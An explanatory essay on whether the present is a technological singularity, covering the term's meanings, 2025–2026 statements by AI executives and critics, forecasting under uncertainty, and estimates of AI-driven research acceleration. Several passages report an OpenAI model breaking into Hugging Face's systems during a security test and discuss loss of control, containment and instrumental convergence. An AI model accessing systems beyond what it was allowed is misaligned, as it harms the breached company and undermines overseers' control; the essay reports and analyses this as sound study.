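# Is the present moment a technological singularity, and does an unpredictable future justify inaction or caution?

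## What "singularity" means, and who says it has arrived

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which machines, or people joined to machines, become more intelligent than any human and start to change the world in ways that nobody beforehand could foresee. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops having a sensible value, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Physicists use it for what lies inside a black hole. The 2026 essay *Is This the Singularity?* explains that the equations that normally describe spacetime no longer make sense there, and that no outside observer can see what happens instead because light cannot escape.

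For decades, the people who discussed the singularity were mostly science-fiction writers, futurists and a few mathematicians and philosophers. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies began to say that it had started. Few of them said which of the word's several meanings they intended, though the right response to the claim depends on the meaning. People can plan for rapid improvement in AI, if that is what the word means. But if it means that nobody can any longer tell what comes next, some people conclude that worrying is pointless and development should carry on, while others conclude that an unknown danger is itself a reason to be careful.

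### Four ideas under one word

The earliest known use of the term is by the mathematician John von Neumann, which we know about because his colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported it in 1958. In the passage, which Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity* (1993), Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology kept advancing faster and faster. Humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The passage does not mention thinking machines. Von Neumann seems to have meant that ordinary progress would accumulate until the old way of life ended.

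In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that later retellings often drop. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His argument is about how capable the machines would become, and the famous passage does not address whether anyone could foresee what they would do.

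Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, took up the idea in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity and listed four ways it might come: a computer that wakes up, a large computer network that wakes up, an interface so close that its user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Whichever came first would mark a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Part of his evidence came from science fiction. Writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" that was getting closer. They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now even interplanetary empires seemed to belong to a future they couldn't foresee. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before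 2005 or after 2030.

It is possible to predict when the singularity will happen without being able to predict what will follow. Vinge also didn't treat the aftermath as completely unpredictable. He offered guesses about it, including human extinction, while admitting that he had "only analogies to point to".

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularised the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises the book as predicting that AI will reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers will essentially merge around 2045. Kurzweil still talks this way, saying in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) that putting language and purpose into machines is "a way of us expanding who we are". He expects people to advance with the machines rather than be left behind by them,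 as they are in Good's account.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separated these ideas in his 2007 essay *Three Major Singularity Schools*. He named the schools accelerating change (Kurzweil's), the event horizon (Vinge's) and the intelligence explosion (Good's), and gave each a modest claim and a bold one. The modest claims are compatible: advances in technology speed up further advances, minds smarter than ours would make the world very strange, and smart minds could build smarter ones. The bold claims conflict. Extending today's smooth technology curves past the arrival of superhuman AI to say what 2099 will look like contradicts the event-horizon school, which says that no human can predict what such a mind would do. It also contradicts the intelligence-explosion school, because superhuman researchers would bend the curve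 upwards.

Each of these ideas can also be true without the others. Machines could improve themselves explosively and the result could still be predictable, if people knew the machines' goals. A world without thinking machines could become unpredictable through war or a run of ordinary inventions, which is close to what von Neumann described. And people could connect themselves to computers in slow, well-publicized stages, without an intelligence explosion or a loss of predictability. So evidence for one sense is not evidence for the rest. From here on, "singularity" means a point past which existing models of the future stop working, unless another sense is specified. This is Vinge's sense, and it is the one that bears on whether to go ahead or hold back.

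### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote, as quoted in The Debrief's *We Are Past the Event Horizon*. The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary that nothing recrosses, but the rest of the essay was milder. Altman expected the transformation to unfold gradually, with each new capability becoming routine as the next arrived. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* notes that he saw only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human direction. Altman said explicitly that this larval version differs from a system updating its own code autonomously. He was using "singularity" to mean accelerating change, which might later lead to Good's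 intelligence explosion.

In January 2026, Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted on X that we had entered the singularity and that "2026 is the year of Singularity", according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*. He posted no definition of the term.

Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, was more careful. Shivam reports that, after Google's developer conference on 20 May, Hassabis said humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity" and described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Whatever he means by the word, he puts the event in the future.

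On the same date, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lecture at Oxford in which he asked, "how do I get my mind right with living through the singularity?" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*). The lecture is the fullest statement by any of these speakers, and it includes dated predictions. Clark expects a team of humans and an AI system to make a Nobel-worthy discovery in April 2027, autonomous companies to have revenues in the tens of millions of dollars in November 2027, and AI systems to be able to design their own successors by December 2028. Such a list would be of little use to him if he believed that models of the future had already stopped working. He does say that if recursive self-improvement happens, anything he might predict "would sound truly crazy", which means he expects prediction to fail only after the last date on his list. In May 2026, then, he thought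 progress was accelerating and that an intelligence explosion was still to come.

The most prominent claims came within one week in July. On 22 July Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent AI advances. Three days later the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" and later "This is the moment." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) also reports him saying that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way", and that he expected it to be "hugely positive, awesome for the world". He spoke days after OpenAI had disclosed that its models, during a security test, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News took his claim to mean that AI can now improve itself, but that definition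 appears in none of the published quotations and goes beyond what he had written a year earlier.

Musk came closer to stating a criterion in a follow-up post, quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, which said that "AI is already superhuman at many things." Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is harder to meet because it requires superiority at everything. Superiority at some tasks is not new, since pocket calculators have outperformed people at arithmetic for half a century. Axios also notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "the AI exponential", which seems a better name for what most of his peers are describing.

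In August the payments company Stripe told its investors in a letter that it dated the start of the singularity to 1 January 2026 and had run the business on that basis since. According to Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*, Stripe conceded that the term was vague and possibly overused. It based the date on shifts in long-term trends, above all a sharp rise in the rate at which people create new firms, and said that the world was becoming harder to predict. Of all the declarations, this one is closest to Vinge's sense of the term, but harder to predict is still far from impossible to predict, and economists measure and model changes like a jump in company formation every year.

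By October, Jack Clark had gone further than in his Oxford lecture. At the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok, he said that the year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun" and that "The singularity is here." Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) describes the mechanism he had in mind. Better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and the improved infrastructure allows better AI. This resembles Good's loop, but with human scientists still involved as supervisors. Clark also presented an economic scenario, which Anthropic's economists call extreme, in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is roughly 9 per cent growth a year, which is far outside modern American experience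 but can still be plotted on a chart.

Such claims were still appearing at the end of November. Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reported for Fortune that Silicon Valley's leaders believe we have entered a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. A week later, Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, cited six days of news as evidence. The news included a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, by an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude. A claimed proof is weak evidence until mathematicians have checked it. Even a correct one would show that machines can help with very hard mathematics, which somewhat supports the claim of a singularity in the explosion sense but hardly supports it in the unpredictability sense.

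### The replies

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complains that none of the executives had defined the term, then tries several definitions and rejects each. He argues that technology has not escaped human control, because "We can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to," and that people have not merged with computers. He also argues that AI does not match the best human experts. By his count, current systems can do at most two of the ten tasks he listed for a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. On the idea that we can no longer peer into the future, he says only that he doesn't think we are there yet, and points to an entrepreneur's post that dismissed the whole discussion as PR. He may well be right, but he gives no reason. He considers Hassabis's word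 "foothills" safer than "singularity."

Most of the other critics judged the claim by Good's sense of the word. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as answering "No, and nor does Altman". Shivam reports his reason, which is that Altman himself had recently said AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. The objection holds if Altman meant an intelligence explosion. If he meant the gradual change described in his 2025 essay, the two remarks are consistent, but he used a stronger word than he needed.

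Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville replied that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." In Popular Science, he describes the singularity as the point when machines take over science and engineering and progress becomes so quick that "you can't keep up". He already sees a small version of this among AI researchers, who no longer know the state of the art in their own field. But failing to keep up is different from being unable to forecast, because a person can fall behind on the literature and still predict next year's benchmark scores rather well from a trend line.

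Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), say a singularity requires a system that repeatedly improves itself and exceeds human intelligence. They find neither feature in current AI. A model's internal parameters stay fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. And "exceed" assumes that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale, when AI beats nearly everyone at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. The second argument is the better one, and it counts against any claim that machines have "passed" us. The first is weaker than it seems, because Good's machine designs other machines, and a model with fixed parameters could in principle do that. Current systems fall outside his definition because people still start and steer each round of training, as the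 University of Sydney also reports.

TechCentral asked two South African experts whether the singularity has arrived. Both used recursive self-improvement as the test, but they disagreed about whether the facts meet it. Steven Boykey Sidley, an investor and columnist, thinks that Claude will do most of the work of building the next Claude, with human oversight "only at the edges", and that the singularity has therefore started. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, does not accept that conclusion.

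James Barrat, an author who has warned about advanced AI for years, agreed with Altman that the singularity had arrived, but he meant a loss, whereas Altman meant a triumph. Barrat said the Hugging Face breach showed that AI had already "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson, of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require more than loss of control. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, and "that didn't happen at all". OpenAI was able to shut the models down.

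The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a doubt for both camps, which is that people might not notice passing the point of no return. Someone who falls into a black hole can never return after crossing the event horizon, yet from their own point of view, he said, "everything still seems the same as before". The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports this comparison and his assessment that AI shows the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but still lacks continual learning, so that working with it is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The point of no return may come at a different time from Vinge's wall, which is a limit on what people can see. If Bostrom is right, the normal feel of daily life is not evidence either way about whether we have passed the point of no return.

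Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, observes in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it. People anywhere on the curve would therefore feel that they were at a critical moment, so the feeling that life is not normal does not show that the present moment is special. Seth concludes that people will recognise the singularity only in hindsight.

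That seems too pessimistic for the unpredictability sense, because forecasts leave records. These records can be used to measure the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead forecasts still beat a simple baseline guess, such as "next year will look like this year". In a singularity that horizon would collapse, and forecasters could notice this while it was happening. Neither Altman nor Marcus offered such a measurement.

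| Sense | Who uses it | Observation that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Von Neumann, Altman in 2025, Stripe | Discoveries, output or new firms outrun their own earlier trend for years, in many fields |
| Machines surpass people | Musk (loosely), Marcus as a test | One system equals the best human experts at every kind of intellectual work |
| Intelligence explosion | Good, Russell, Riemer and Peter, Sidley, Rosman; Clark in part | An AI system plans, designs and trains a better successor without human direction, and the successor does the same, faster |
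| Unpredictability | Vinge; Stripe in part | Forecasters with good records stop beating a simple baseline, at shorter and shorter range and on many subjects |
| Loss of control | Barrat, Jackson in part | People try to stop or correct a system and fail |
| Merger | Kurzweil | People with hardware joined to their brains do intellectual work that no unaided person can |

### Risk, deep uncertainty, inaction and caution

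"Nobody knows what will happen" can describe very different amounts of ignorance. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between *risk* and *uncertainty*. Under risk, people know the odds. A champagne maker, for example, loses a fairly steady share of bottles to bursting and can enter the loss in the accounts as an ordinary cost. Under uncertainty, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty, people may know what could happen but have no set of similar cases from which to calculate the odds. Clark's forecast for December 2028 is of this kind, because the event is reasonably clear but there is no set of earlier civilisations in which to count how often it occurred. Some decision theorists deny that Knight's distinction is real, because anyone who has to bet on the forecast will reveal odds of some sort. Those odds would still rest on judgement rather than on observed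 frequencies.

*Deep uncertainty* goes further, because people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities, or how good or bad they would be. Kurzweil's merger is an example of the last kind of disagreement. He regards it as the fulfilment of what humans are. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune quotes beside him, warns that after enough changes to the brain "the person who remains may not even be you", so people who enhance themselves may be ending their lives without knowing it. The two could agree on every detail of the procedure and still disagree about whether the patient survived, so more data about the brain might not settle the question.

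In its strongest form, Vinge's claim implies deep uncertainty, because if it is true, we cannot even list the possible outcomes. Under weaker versions, we can still name some outcomes and compare them. People who disagree about how likely those outcomes are may still agree that extinction is worse than a recession.

Of the two responses, *inaction* means leaving AI development on its current course, with no deliberate measure to change it. Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in computing facilities, as Clark says, in a race between firms and between countries. If governments and voters do nothing, the laboratories will keep running. Halting AI would be a very large action, even though it can sound like doing nothing. Someone would have to order the halt, get rivals and foreign governments to accept it, and check that they complied.

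Clark says it would likely be good "to elegantly slow" the technology if that were possible, but that the race will continue without a coordinated global slowdown. In July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia asked governments to prepare ways of slowing frontier AI development in case automated research begins to compound too fast. Such preparation would be a form of action even though it would not stop any development today. Shivam quotes one of the signatories, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

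*Caution* means giving something up now to make a bad outcome less likely or less severe. It is not the same as going slowly. Suppose two companies train the same model in the same month, but only one pays for an isolated test network and holds back the release until outsiders have examined the system. That company is the cautious one, though both are going ahead. Marcus claims that a physical firewall would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. If he is right, OpenAI could have been cautious by buying one, and still run the test.

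A halt can also be careless. Vinge thought that forbidding advances in automation "merely assures that someone else will get them first", and a country that stopped its own laboratories without asking who would carry on might lose a great deal and be no safer. He believed that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible. But he thought people still had "the freedom to establish initial conditions" and so could influence how it happened, though he added that, as with starting an avalanche, the right nudge may not be clear.

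## Why AI might make the future unpredictable

Vinge said that existing models of the future would stop working. Writers on the subject suggest three possible causes. Machines may become smarter than the people trying to predict them. Progress in AI may speed up further progress, so that a small error in today's measurements grows into a huge one within a few years. The processes that produced past data may also change, partly because people act on forecasts. None of these would make everything unpredictable, and each argument has its own weakness.

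### Minds better than the forecaster's

Vinge first ran into the problem while writing fiction. He had planned a story about the first human with an amplified mind, and when he tried writing a similar one, the magazine editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To write down the thoughts of a character smarter than himself, an author would have to think of them first.

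Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI risk, quotes that letter and explains the difficulty with an argument about chess. If you could predict which move Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would make in any position, you could play that move yourself and be as strong as Deep Blue. Since you are not that strong, you can't predict its moves. Its programmers gave up the ability to predict them when they built a program that played better than they did. If machines surpass people at science, business and politics too, much of what happens will depend on decisions that no person could have predicted.

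The programmers did know that Deep Blue would try to win, and the stronger they made it, the more confident they could be that it would succeed. Yudkowsky, who wrote much of Arbital, called it Vingean uncertainty when we become less confident about each step but more confident about the outcome.

You can expect to lose a chess game to Deep Blue without being able to predict its moves. Arbital illustrates this with a second, imaginary program called RandomBlue. You write down a probability for each move Deep Blue might make next, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your predictions for any single turn are the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably seen something good that you missed, and you should expect to do worse than you thought. If RandomBlue makes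 the same move, it has probably just blundered. You are confident about the result because you know that Deep Blue is trying to win and is good at it, and no list of probabilities for its next move contains that knowledge.

So the argument from superior minds is weak where people know the machine's goal. But Deep Blue is an easy case, because its programmers wrote its goal themselves and chess has only three results. Someone who knew that a superhuman system was trying to raise a company's revenue could predict that revenue would rise, but might have no idea what would happen to the company's customers. Most of what people want to know about the future concerns side effects like these.

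We can predict some of an AI's behavior without knowing its goal. An Arbital article gives the example of finding a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. Nobody knows what the machine is for, but an engineer could work out that the cables carry power efficiently. Very different goals require some of the same means, which AI-risk writers call instrumental convergence. A forecaster might therefore be fairly sure that a powerful system would secure a supply of energy, even while quite unsure what it would use the energy for.

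How predictable a machine is also depends on where it can act. In noughts and crosses, a careful person knows the best play, so no machine can surprise them by playing better. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. A program that can only output chess moves is easy to contain, unlike an AI agent with internet access, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that people lose the ability to predict the machine's moves only "without machine aid". They can run a copy of the system and see what it does, although a copy in a test faces a simpler world than the original will.

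The superior mind would also be limited in what it could foresee. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so after 12 bounces an initial error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. No intelligence, however great, could predict the bounces after that. In such a domain, "the better player will get what it wants" is a much less reliable forecast than in chess. But a player who can work the flippers doesn't need to see 12 bounces ahead, and a capable machine could likewise correct its course as it went.

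### Progress that feeds on itself

Good's feedback argument can be applied to today's AI research. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, notes that many of an AI researcher's tasks can be broken into pieces that take a person a few hours, and the best AI systems can now handle work of that length. If AI takes over more of this work, the rate of progress will depend on how far AI has already advanced. Clark expects that full automation would take people across a Rubicon into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future" (quoted in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*).

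A short equation shows where the difficulty comes from. Let x be the capability of AI systems, on a scale where today's level is 1, and let t be the time in years:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+e)

Here k is today's growth rate. Dividing both sides by x gives a growth rate of k·x^e at any later time, so e describes how the growth rate responds to progress. If e is zero, the growth rate never changes and x grows exponentially. If e is negative, improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and growth slows. If e is positive, growth speeds up as capability rises. To solve the equation, put everything with x on one side and integrate from x = 1, which gives

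x = (1 − e·k·t)^(−1/e)

When e is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/(e·k) and x goes to infinity, which mathematicians call a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, notes that economists commonly use an equation of this form, with r in place of 1 + e.

With k = 0.7, capability doubles in about a year at first. The table gives x for four values of e.

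| e | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | x becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 7.6 | never |
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 16 | never |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 11 | 27 | after 14.3 years |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 27 | 450 | after 4.8 years |

After one year the highest value is only 16 per cent above the lowest, and nobody can measure AI capability that precisely. After four years the highest is about 59 times the lowest. Observers don't know k beforehand either, which makes forecasting harder. An exponential with k = 0.786 and e = 0 reaches the same point after one year as the curve with e = 0.3, so a single year's growth fits both. By the fourth year that exponential has reached only 23. The blogger Zvi similarly argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that slightly misjudging the acceleration can make a forecast badly wrong about when an event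 happens or how it unfolds.

More years of data would help, but the curves only separate clearly once the fast one is well under way. In the e = 0.3 case, the acceleration would be obvious by the third year, but less than two years would remain. The value of e may also change. Forethought shows that whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, since faster progress later can make up for slow progress now. An estimate of e above zero over the past two years is therefore evidence for an explosion, and an estimate below zero is evidence against one, but neither is conclusive.

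The choice of scale also matters, because intelligence has no natural unit. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a player of fixed strength. A process with e = 0 on one scale has e = −1 on the logarithm of that scale. Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, a machine's average time between errors becomes infinite when it stops making errors on the tasks in the test.

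The forecast fails because nobody knows e well enough, not because the equation contains an infinity. Anyone who knew k and e exactly could calculate x for any date before the blow-up. But even if we knew x perfectly, we would not know what a system 450 times as capable would do with its capability, for the reasons given in the argument from superior minds.

Physical limits keep x from becoming infinite. Each round of improvement takes time, since someone has to train a model, run experiments or build a chip factory. Forethought calls this the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, and x stays finite however much each round adds. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described what could happen without a minimum. If computers design their successors, and the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, and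 each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, then infinitely many doublings fit into four years, but no factory could keep to that schedule.

Forethought expects growth to pass through a series of regimes. It starts as an exponential at human speed, accelerates while automation shortens each round of improvement, settles into a faster exponential when the rounds can't get any shorter, and flattens as it nears a ceiling. The ceiling might come from hardware, algorithms, training data or the energy of a single star. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models similar limits with a delay before each improvement leads to better research and a "frontier hardness" that makes further gains harder as capability rises. These limits make growth less extreme but not much easier to forecast, because nobody knows how high the ceiling is or how short the rounds can become.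 Even steady growth can be alarming, because if AI only made research ten times faster, people would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

### What companies and outsiders measured in 2026

Because the sign of e matters so much, several groups tried in 2026 to find out how strong the feedback already was. Most of their raw figures came from the companies themselves.

Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index in September. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used internal messages and documents to grade its research work on a six-step scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where the AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads 26 per cent of the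 work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. No area of the work had reached AL5.

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. However, the figures are self-reported, and they measure Claude's share of the work rather than the speed of research. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only a third faster.

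OpenAI made a comparable claim the same month in its post "Research acceleration". It said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks lasting a few days while people set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours.

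How much this speeds up research is harder to say. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on its tests of the model, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, estimates about 1.55-fold, with low confidence, and suggests that well-informed Anthropic employees would probably agree with a figure near that. People are bad at this kind of self-assessment. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. In METR's 2025 trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers thought the tools had helped.

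In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most careful attempt to draw an answer from such figures. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In the equation above, this means asking whether e is positive when x is the efficiency of AI algorithms. They estimate how strongly each of the three links in the loop passes on an improvement.

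- More research effort brings better algorithms. In the past, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both roughly tripled each year, so they put the strength of this link at 1.
- Better algorithms bring more capable models. Each time the effective computing power behind a model grows by a factor of about 2.7, its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rises by about 6.5 points.
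- More capable models add to research effort. Hardly any direct evidence exists for this link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be.

The loop sustains itself if the product of the three links exceeds 1. The last link must therefore be stronger than 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to add about 15 per cent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by spreading the staff's fourfold speed-up over the 16 points that separate Opus 4.8 from a model of February 2025, when the measured benefit was close to nothing. That gives about 9 per cent a point. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger.

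This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold gain per year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. Using tenfold and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent would exceed. However, they also consider the fourfold speed-up very likely too high. If Redwood and Anthropic's staff mean roughly the same thing by a speed-up, Redwood's 1.55-fold estimate would give less than 3 per cent a point, which is below both thresholds. Redwood's outside estimate therefore supports "not yet" fairly well, while Anthropic's own figure gives almost no support to either answer.

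The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay on the blog Noahpinion. He thinks the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and putting Redwood's figure through Cunningham's formula happens to give a result near the lower end of that range. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, also on Noahpinion, sums up his reasons: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, each gain in capability adds less speed than the last, further progress needs exponentially more chips and money, and the public record shows no acceleration. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

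Later evidence has weakened his last objection more than the others. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Later in the autumn, METR published a report on Anthropic's internal research. Noahpinion quotes the report's finding that progress had sped up in late 2025, that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and that AI accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration. METR called the figure a guess, and it rests on data that outsiders can't see. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, says that Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. That acknowledges only a possibility, and a recent doubling would not contradict the system card, which reported no sustained one.

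Part of the disagreement comes from using different capability indexes. METR used Anthropic's internal index, while Naam's critics and supporters mostly argue from Epoch's public one. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found earlier in the year that the two gave different results and could get no clear explanation. His best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agent tasks, while advanced mathematics accounts for more of the change in Epoch's. He would follow Anthropic's because coding matters more to the feedback loop. That is reasonable, but it means trusting a figure that only Anthropic can compute.

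The loop might also speed up some abilities more than others. Transformer reports that synthetic training data works well so far in mathematics and programming, where a machine can generate many problems and keep the ones whose answers prove correct. This is much harder for work that can't be checked automatically. Cunningham and colleagues consider a near-term acceleration in such narrow abilities more likely than one across all abilities. They also expect "growth spurts" that end when the possible improvements run out. For example, if a piece of software already runs at half of its greatest possible efficiency, AI can double that efficiency only once.

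At a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, specialists disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration was. Some people in the field see AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI*, still calls automated AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise". In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI who now warn about it, published a paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark and others. The list of names shows that people at different companies share the concern, but it doesn't establish the value of e.

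The latest reports are the least certain. *2027*, a blog post by The Random Archivist, reports that OpenAI's system card of 17 November rated one of its models "High" for AI self-improvement, and that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill." The post cites no independent check. If the rating is reported correctly, it is OpenAI's judgement of its own model. Brin's remark describes people and models working together, and most large laboratories could describe their work the same way.

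### Processes that change, and people who react

Every forecast from data assumes that whatever produced the data will keep working the same way. This assumption failed badly in economics in the 1970s. In earlier decades, low unemployment had gone with high inflation, and some governments concluded that they could reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation. But once workers and firms expected inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and both inflation and unemployment rose. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that, more generally, a statistical relationship that held under one policy may vanish under another because people adjust their behaviour to the policy.

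In a much larger example, Vinge contrasts animals, which adapt at the speed of natural selection, with people, who can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Someone who used the fossil record to predict the speed of change over the last ten thousand years would have been badly wrong, however good the record was. Vinge thought that machines able to run such trials much faster than people would cause another increase in the speed of change as large as that one.

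Cunningham and colleagues face this problem in their own estimate. They infer the strength of the link between research effort and better algorithms from years when people did nearly all the research and progress was steady. They don't expect the method to hold if recursive self-improvement pushes growth off its steady path, so the calculation is least reliable in the case people want it to detect.

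However, a change of regime can break a trend without making everything after it unpredictable. Someone who sees the change coming can sometimes model growth both before and after it, as Forethought does with its staircase of growth rates. Many facts will also carry over. For example, automated researchers would still need electricity, and factories would still make the chips they designed.

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, but nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. Popper concluded that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history either. His reasoning resembles the argument about Deep Blue, with future scientists in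 place of the stronger player.

Popper's conclusion is broader than his premises allow. You can't write out next year's mathematical proofs today, but you can forecast how many there will be, or what solar panels will cost, without knowing how engineers will bring the price down. His argument also applied equally in 1850, so it can't by itself show that the present is a singularity. AI would shorten the prediction horizon by speeding up discovery. Suppose forecasters can usefully see ten years ahead at the present pace. If automated research packed a decade of discoveries into a year, the same skill would let them see only one year ahead.

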